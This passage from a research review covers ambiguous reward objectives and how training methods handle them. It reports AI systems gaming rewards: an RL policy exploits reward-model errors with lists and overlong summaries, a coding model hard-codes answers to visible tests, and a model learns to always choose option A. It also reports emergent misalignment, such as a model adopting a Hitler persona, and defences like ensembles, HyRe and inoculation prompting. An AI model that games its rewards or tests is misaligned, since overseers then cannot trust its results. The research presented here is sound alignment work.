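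Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each history, so it isn't clear how far the pattern extends.

Language models can learn similar shortcuts. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice maths questions for which the correct answer was always option A. As in CoinRun, the reward was always correct but fitted two goals, solving the problem and choosing A. On questions with shuffled answers, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. The same model trained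 on shuffled answers got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time, so size alone doesn't determine which goal a model learns.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which seemed not to represent the coin, some of these models still worked out the right answer. According to a language model that judged the transcripts, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters gave reasoning that supported the correct option but selected a wrong one on about 66% of questions. Under a stricter check, which looked for the correct final number in the reasoning, the figure was 19%. By either measure, training had changed what the model selected more than what it could work out, so it still had what it needed to pursue the intended goal.

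Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored some models but not others. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. That test had only 50 questions, but the result fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

Stating the goal is an obvious way to remove the ambiguity for a language model. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this in Boat Race, a grid world in which an agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. They scored progress around the track separately from the reward that the agent observed. The table gives the progress scores:

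| Model | Told to complete laps? | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 48.42 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem, since the reasoning model did better without being told the goal. But telling the other model the goal raised its score by 31 points, so ambiguity did contribute. The remaining gap could be due to poor navigation as much as to a wrong goal.

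A stated goal doesn't always override older associations either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reliably fetched keys when it needed them to open doors, but was also drawn to useless keys. This may be because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

An agent can also behave well while pursuing the wrong goal. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, the reasoning model scored well on a test of whether agents resist interruption. Its transcripts showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

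## Language models: combining several reward models

Developers who use several reward models for a language model usually train the same kind of model several times on the same comparisons and hope that the resulting models make different mistakes. They seldom choose the models to represent different readings of the objective. The models are still candidate rewards, because they all fit the comparisons about equally well. Whether they cover the intended reward depends on how they score answers unlike those in the training data.

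### From comparisons to over-optimisation

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training adjusts the reward model r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic formula that relates scores to choices. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

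The next stage trains the language model, which is now the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the language model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀, as the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives, and β sets the price of drifting. The best policy has a simple form:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Scoring errors therefore have an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates one answer by two points, the odds of getting that answer rather than a correctly scored one rise by a factor of about 7 when β is 1, and about 485 million when β is 0.1.

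The comparisons usually involve answers from earlier models, so developers only know how accurate the reward model is for answers like those. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that nobody has compared. Over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking, begins when the policy gains more from the reward model's errors than from real improvements. A higher β limits the damage, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty doesn't correct the errors, and that developers want the policy to drift wherever it can really improve.

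### What each rule does with disagreement

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | eight give 2, two give −2 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.08 |
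| Modest | all give 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unanimous | all give 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean ranks the disputed answer above the modest one, while the two cautious rules rank it below. All three rules rank the unanimous answer first, and would do so even if all ten models had overrated it.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to have comparable zero points. Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. One model might score two answers 3 and 1, while another scores them −10 and −12. The difference is 2 in both cases, but the minimum always comes from the second model, so the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

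Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the intended reward, so they could check when the learned score diverged from it. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. When the ensemble was used only to pick the best of many sampled answers, there was no over-optimisation with the minimum score or a variance penalty, but there was with the mean score when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

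### Members that share a mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues came to a less hopeful conclusion using real preference data. To find out where the variety in an ensemble comes from, they pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

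The 25 reward models performed almost identically on familiar data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models scored the preferred summary higher 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more on new answers, where two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers. Disagreement also grew as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

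So these ensembles do disagree in some of the places where it matters, and the disagreement helps. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and used them to choose among sampled summaries. A larger reward model then judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used for choosing | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
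| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The rule for combining the reward models mattered less than which models were combined. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the minimum did worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the summary task.

During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the policy's training objective kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those data detected more over-optimisation.

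The clearest failures were stylistic. In the helpful-assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the individual reward models, or with the whole ensemble, the share rose to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty tends to show up near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

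The two studies define ground truth differently. Coste and colleagues took their labels from another reward model, which may be easier for a reward model to imitate than human judgement. I therefore expect their results to overstate what an ensemble can do with real preferences, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

### Why more members don't remove a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of J reward models scores an answer at its true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ on average. The variance of the ensemble's mean error is then

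σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. A hundred such models are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and the equivalent never exceeds 2, however many are averaged.

Choosing from more answers can easily outweigh the benefit of adding members to the ensemble. When the policy picks the highest-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the ensemble's average overestimate of that answer grows with the square root of log K. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%. If the correlation between members is 0.5, going from five members to a hundred lowers it by only 8%.

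They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If h is any function of the answer that averages zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores, and the disagreement between members, unchanged. Ten scores of 2 could mean a good answer that every member scored correctly or a poor one that every member overrated. This is partial identifiability again, and more reward models of the same kind don't help. Developers need an outside measure of quality, preferably two whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

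*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It derives how quickly an average of reward models from different training runs improves as the number of runs grows, and uses this to explain why ensembles reduce over-optimisation. But adding runs only brings the ensemble closer to what the runs reward on average, so if most of them favour answers with lists, the ensemble will too.

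Using unrelated models is an obvious way to make their errors less correlated. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with four language models from different developers, one of them the model in training. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. It was smoother than the reward from a single judge. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose at first, but fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The judges were prompted models of modest size, not reward models trained on comparisons, but the result suggests that models with different pretraining can still make the same mistakes.

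### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running ten reward models takes about ten times as much compute as running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the models' weights to make a single reward model. The averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough together after fine-tuning.

In tests on summaries, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the language model that had supplied the training labels, so the figure measures how well the policy matched that model's preferences. Averaging delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Using ten models instead of six delayed it further but did not raise the best quality reached.

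In Ramé and colleagues' simplified model, weight averaging also gives rare features less influence than score averaging does. A feature that a training run learns with probability p has influence p when one averages scores and p² when one averages weights. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has 9 times the influence of one that 10% learn under score averaging, and 81 times under weight averaging. This is useful when the rare features are noise. With 25% of labels flipped, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble did.

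Weight averaging is risky for coverage. If only a few runs have learned the intended feature, averaging nearly erases it, and if every run has learned to reward lists, averaging leaves that preference intact. Weight averaging also requires the models to share their pretraining, which rules out varying the pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

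### How cautious to be

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution p over possible scores. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a worse distribution Q, but pays for the change:

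r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice is Q\* = p · exp(−r/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Then log(Q\*/p) = −r/β − log Z, so the payment equals −E_Q\*[r] − β log Z. The expected score cancels, which leaves the effective reward:

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty on changes keeps r̃ close to the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty vanishes and r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces exactly to the variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β).

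For the disputed answer above, with eight scores of 2 and two of −2, the results are:

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two dissenters from 20% to 93%. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives the answer a score far below the lowest that any member gave it, and no weighted average of the members' scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

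They also suggest using the same β here as in the KL penalty, so developers have one less number to tune. This could make the policy extremely cautious. Ramé and colleagues, for example, trained with a KL coefficient of 0.003, which would multiply the variance by 167. A standard deviation of only 0.1 between the reward models would then lower an answer's score by 1.67 points. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ but report no experiments showing which values work.

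Uncertainty by itself also doesn't require caution. Another derivation in the same paper treats the policy as a Bayesian inference and gives +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the disputed answer's score to 1.78 at β = 1. The minus sign reflects a decision to guard against exploitation. Both formulas give exactly 2 for the unanimous answer, so the sign makes no difference there.

All these penalties depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate it: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters inside the model, random dropout of parts of a single model, and a Bayesian linear layer. Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. The paper's ranking of the methods rewards confident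 correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. Gains diminished as the models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

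Starting every member from one well-trained reward model makes the ensemble more accurate, but probably also makes its members share more errors. *RewardUQ* would not detect this drawback, because it uses a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't run reinforcement learning. Good uncertainty estimates on ordinary answers may be of little use on the strange answers an optimiser finds.

### Caution before the reward model comes in

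Developers can also be cautious by keeping the policy close to its starting point in an earlier stage of training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later over-optimisation worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and varied how strongly each version was kept close to the starting model. They then trained each version against the mean score of three smaller reward models while tracking its accuracy on grade-school maths problems.

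They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the reward, relative to its initial value, outran accuracy, relative to its own.

| Pull towards the starting model (β) | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that a strong pull makes the answers less varied, and that the policy then quickly exploits the answers on which the reward models disagree. Their evidence for this is weak. The entropy of the answers, used to measure their variety, was almost the same in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix shows entropy rising with β, although it would have to fall for their explanation to hold. Three numbers come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. By their own measure, the reward had grown less than accuracy for most of the training.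 The penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the first stage may not be responsible for the difference.

In the experiment, the ensemble members disagreed, but the policy trained on their mean, which ignores disagreement. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test whether a variance penalty would have reduced the damage.

### Spreading answers over the candidates

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, don't merge the scores of each answer at all. Their method, ROSA, draws n answers from the policy and credits the policy with the best of them under each candidate reward. It then averages over the candidates:

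J(π) = E_R [ E_{y₁, …, yₙ ∼ π} [ max_i R(x, yᵢ) ] ]

Suppose there are two candidate reward models. The first has a 70% probability of being correct and gives 1 point for answer A and nothing for anything else. The second has a 30% probability and does the same for answer B. A policy trained on the average reward always gives A. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that with n = 2, the best policy under ROSA gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the same split as a weighted sum of logarithms would produce. With n = 8, their formula gives about 53% and 47%.

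This variety lowers the chance of satisfying the intended reward if the user sees only one answer. The policy that always gives A satisfies it with probability 70%, while the mixed policy does so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If the user sees two answers and can pick, the mixed policy succeeds 79% of the time, while the policy that always gives A stays at 70%. ROSA thus applies the coverage approach to the policy's behaviour and leaves the selection among answers for later.

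ROSA can work even when the candidate rewards are exact opposites. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small network to write lists of integers under two rewards. One gave +1 if every integer had the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if every integer had the opposite parity. The other reversed the signs. The two rewards always averaged zero, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of list about equally often.

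But the maximum depends only on the best answer, so ROSA doesn't penalise a policy for including a terrible answer alongside a good one. That may be acceptable for drafts that a person will read before using, but it would be dangerous for an agent that acts on each answer, such as one that moved Filan's money up or down with equal probability.

The test closest to an ordinary ensemble used maths problems with eight judges each. Each judge gave 1 point to an answer that matched its own target. Depending on the version of the test, six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target, and the policy had no information about which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the mean or on either of two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Models trained with ROSA were also more likely to solve unseen competition problems from AIME 2025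 when they had several attempts.

Pessimism failed here because it penalizes answers that the judges disagree on, and in this test the dissenting judges were often right. A single wrong judge is enough to bring the minimum score for the correct answer down to 0. With six correct judges, the mean minus the standard deviation is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. With three, it is 0.38 − 0.48 = −0.11, which is worse than the 0 for an answer that every judge rejects.

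At least one judge had the correct target in every version of the test, so the set always contained the intended reward. There was no such guarantee for Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. If all eight judges favoured lists, ROSA would spread its answers over eight kinds of list. Even when one judge is right, somebody still has to find out which. One method, HyRe, does this by using a few labelled examples to reweight the members of an ensemble.

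## Language models: picking out the intended reading from a few examples

HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting) trains many reward models together and chooses among them only after someone supplies a few labelled examples. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, intend it mainly for adapting a general reward model to a particular user or task. Two of them, Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, also developed DivDis, which trains image classifiers to disagree.

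### How HyRe works

As in DivDis, the candidates are heads on one shared network, here a language model. Each of up to 100 heads scores an answer separately. A hundred heads add 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion (about 0.03%), far fewer than 100 separate reward models would need.

All the heads train on the same comparisons, and nothing in the loss rewards them for differing. They differ because each has a small random network attached, which training never changes. This network's output is added to the trainable part's output to give the head's score, so the trainable part learns to make up the difference. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 5. If one head's fixed network gives 3, its trainable part learns to add 2. If another's gives −1, its trainable part learns to add 6. The totals agree on familiar answers but can differ on unfamiliar ones, where the trainable parts haven't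 learned the right correction. Lee and colleagues also tried penalties that reward heads for differing, as DivDis does, but their early experiments suggested that these often make the heads diverse but inaccurate.

The heads start with equal weights. After someone labels a few comparisons, head k gets the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_k is the number of those comparisons that the head gets wrong. Each mistake shrinks a head's weight by a factor of e, about 2.72, relative to a head that got the same comparison right. With three heads and two examples, the calculation looks like this:

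| Head | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mistakes | exp(−mistakes) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 1 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |

On a new pair of answers, head 1 scores the first answer one point below the second, head 2 scores it one point above, and head 3 scores it two points above. With equal weights, the first answer leads by 0.67 points. With the new weights, its lead is −0.665 + 0.245 + 0.180 = −0.24, so the ensemble ranks the second answer higher.

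Counting mistakes works better here than the usual logarithmic loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled example can almost eliminate a good head. On DoNotAnswer, a dataset about questions a model should decline, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe counted mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used the logarithmic loss.

HyRe's weights are never negative and sum to one, so it can only produce rewards in the convex hull of its heads. It could not recover "make humans happy" from the two muddled rewards in the earlier example, because doing so requires a weight of −0.75. Lee and colleagues accept this limit because unrestricted weights would be unreliable with so few labels.

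### Results on RewardBench

Lee and colleagues attached heads to existing reward models, trained them on a general preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, a suite of 27 datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. They gave HyRe separate examples for each dataset. The table shows overall accuracy for two of the models.

| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
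| Original model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Ensemble with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example per dataset | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best single head | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

At 2 billion parameters, one example per dataset lowered the score, and five only brought the ensemble back to the level of the original model. A single comparison is weak evidence about a head, but HyRe still gives every head that got it right 2.72 times the weight of every head that got it wrong. One example also hurt when Lee and colleagues used HyRe to pick the best of several summaries. The win rate was 61.4% with equal weights, 60.0% after one example and 63.5% after 16. However, one example slightly helped the 8-billion-parameter model.

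Using ten examples for each of 27 datasets requires 270 labels that the original model did not need. The gains were also uneven. At 2 billion parameters, ten examples raised accuracy on reasoning from the original model's 91.2% to 93.5%, but accuracy on difficult chat questions was 74.7%, which stayed below the original model's 77.2%.

The last two rows of the table are upper limits because they use the test labels to choose the head or the weights, but they suggest that the smaller ensemble contained a much better reward than HyRe found. With ten examples, HyRe closed less than half of the gap between equal weights and the best weights. For this model, choosing among the candidates limited performance as much as producing them did.

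With 20 examples, keeping a mixture also worked better than settling on one head. Lee and colleagues tried a version that puts nearly all the weight on the heads with the fewest mistakes. Averaged over ten of the datasets, its accuracy was 92.9% with either one example or 20, while the standard rule's rose from 92.7% to 93.7%. Adding heads also helped, with diminishing returns. With 20 examples, accuracy was 90.9% with five heads, 93.0% with 25 and 93.7% with 100.

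Choosing examples carefully helped much less than it did for DivDis. With ten examples, picking the comparisons on which the ensemble was most uncertain gave 87.5%, against 87.3% for random ones. A likely reason is that each head differs from the ensemble on about 19% of comparisons, so even a random comparison usually separates some of the heads.

### Helpful or harmless

Lee and colleagues used two sets of human judgements from Anthropic, one about which answer is more helpful and one about which is less harmful, to test how much adapting to one goal worsens performance on the other.

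| Reward model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe with helpful examples | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe with harmless examples | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpful data | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Compared with equal weights, adapting to harmless examples raised the harmlessness score by 6.8 points and lowered helpfulness by 2.1. Adapting to helpful examples raised helpfulness by 2.1 points and harmlessness by 0.3. But the original model is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding whether to use HyRe. Compared with that model, adapting to helpful examples raised helpfulness by 0.4 points and lowered harmlessness by about 1. Lee and colleagues write that adaptation preserves or slightly improves the other score, but in their results, adapting to harmless examples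 lowered helpfulness.

Fine-tuning moved the model much further in both directions. Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 32% means a model trained on one set of judgements usually disagreed with the other set. With harmless examples, HyRe moved only about 30% of the way from the equal-weight ensemble to the model fine-tuned on harmless data. The heads had been trained on general preferences and may have contained only a weak version of the harmless reading.

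### Different people and a different world

HyRe made almost no difference on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. On each dataset's own measure, the score stayed at 58.1 for toxic comments, 54.2 for product reviews and 32.8 for satellite images, and rose from 30.9 to 31.0 for wildlife camera photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the heads did not cover the right behaviour, because these shifts come from changes in the data rather than differences in preference.

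When people disagree, the training data contain evidence for each view. If some annotators preferred blunt answers and others gentle ones, some heads can favor each style, and a few labels show which heads suit a particular user. But a wildlife camera's training photographs may contain nothing about the background or lighting of a new forest. The heads then differ there only because their fixed networks differ, and there is no particular reason for any of them to be right. And a hundred heads trained on the corridor with the coin on square 5 could all end up rewarding square 5.

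This division has exceptions. On a fifth WILDS dataset, which tests tumour detection at a hospital absent from training, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. HyRe gained nothing on the product reviews, even though the shift there is to new reviewers, who presumably have their own standards. Its benefit depends on whether some head, or some mixture of heads, does better than the average in the new situation. Conflicting preferences in the training data make that more likely but do not guarantee it.

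### The intended reward when raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish between a person who wavers and a population that is divided. Lee and colleagues write it as

P(i ≻ j) = P(θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ)

where θ is an answer's score and each ε is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution. A probability of 70% could describe one person who chooses the first answer seven times in ten. It could equally describe a population in which everyone has a firm view and 70% prefer the first answer. There is one intended reward in the first case and at least two in the second.

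Pooling the data erases this difference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores, with the individual scores added later. It also cites evidence that models trained on pooled labels receive as much reward for a decisive choice when annotators are split as when they agree.

One response is to give each person their own reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), which, like HyRe, puts several reward heads on a shared network and fits a new annotator's weights from a few comparisons. LoRe learns heads that span the ways annotators' preferences vary, whereas HyRe's heads differ because of random networks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a similar set of directions in which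 preferences vary, but from judgements that aren't linked to individual annotators, and uses them to steer the policy itself.

Another response is to learn a set of reward functions instead of a single one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set that matches how annotators' preferences are divided, so if 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, 70% of the reward functions should score that answer higher. No function in the set has to be the correct one, and each can be used to train a separate policy.

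This condition leaves some ambiguity even with unlimited data. Suppose half of the annotators prefer blunt answers to gentle ones on one prompt, and half prefer short answers to long ones on another. Two rewards could match both splits if one favours blunt, short answers and the other favours gentle, long ones. A pair that favours blunt, long answers and gentle, short ones would match equally well. If the dataset doesn't record which judgements came from the same annotator, it can't show which preferences go together, and the resulting rewards may not match any annotator's preferences.

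A personal reward makes sense for an answer that only one user reads, but it is less suitable for rules that protect other people. If a user supplies five examples that all favour dangerous answers, HyRe will shift weight towards the heads that score such answers highly. Lee and colleagues recommend filtering the examples and restricting the kinds of feedback that users can give, so developers still choose part of the objective for everyone. When a decision affects many people, somebody also has to choose how to combine their views. *Hidden Consensus* cites research that treats this choice as a value judgement and not a neutral technical step, and earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

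### Steering a single model

Other methods change what a single model learns from ambiguous data, without producing a list of candidates. The developer names a reading the model should not learn, then trains the model in a way meant to discourage that reading.

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it as projecting the model's internal activations away from the unwanted concept throughout training. If h is an activation, written as a list of numbers, and u is a direction of length one that represents the concept, the projection is

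h′ = h − (u·h)u

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The training updates pass through the same projection, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. The developer must first find directions that represent the concept, and the method can't remove a concept that those directions miss.

Inoculation prompting influences which habits a model keeps from training by adding only one sentence to each training example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the tests omitted it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal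 capitalisation.

The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the unwanted behaviour, so training needs to change the model less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose the model gives a certain kind of cheating answer 0.1% of the time, or 10% of the time when a prompt requests it, and such answers make up 20% of the training data. Training then has to raise the log-probability by ln(20/0.1) = 5.3 without the prompt, but only by ln(20/10) = 0.7 with it.

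Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on several kinds of flawed data. In one test, which resembled Waterbirds, they trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambience have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. A prompt about a different concept, such as shoe size, did much worse.

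In another test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than before training. The more strongly a prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, the model ignored every prompt before training, so this measure could not help choose between them. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a task about flattering users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

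Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to know the unwanted behaviour in advance, which is a serious limit when the objective is ambiguous. A classifier inoculated against reading the captions in HappyFaces could still use the lighting, or any other cue that fits the labels. Developers could use a varied set of candidates to see which unwanted readings fit the data before they write the prompt.

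### Unwanted readings that return

Much of the work on inoculation concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. The training examples fit both a narrow reading ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("be malicious"). Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad behaviour on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow one. According to Riché and colleagues, other researchers reported a 75–90% reduction during production reinforcement learning.

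In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that the broad reading often survives. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, each paired with an unusual formatting instruction. Given that instruction, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of answers. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the test included the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test used wording very similar to that prompt.

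In one test, training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it about other things with the inoculation prompt restored. When the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when they came from another model. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment with prompts that were only similar to the inoculation prompt or opposite to it.

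In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word for a quarantined environment. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and rose to 0.51 when the test prompt mentioned quarantine and to 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that test prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. Inoculation therefore seems to work more like HyRe's reweighting than like deleting a candidate, since the model keeps the unwanted reading but uses it less by default.

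Leaving the inoculation prompt off some examples can weaken this link. Across six setups, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that doing so preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average and let less of the unwanted behaviour return, though not in every setup.

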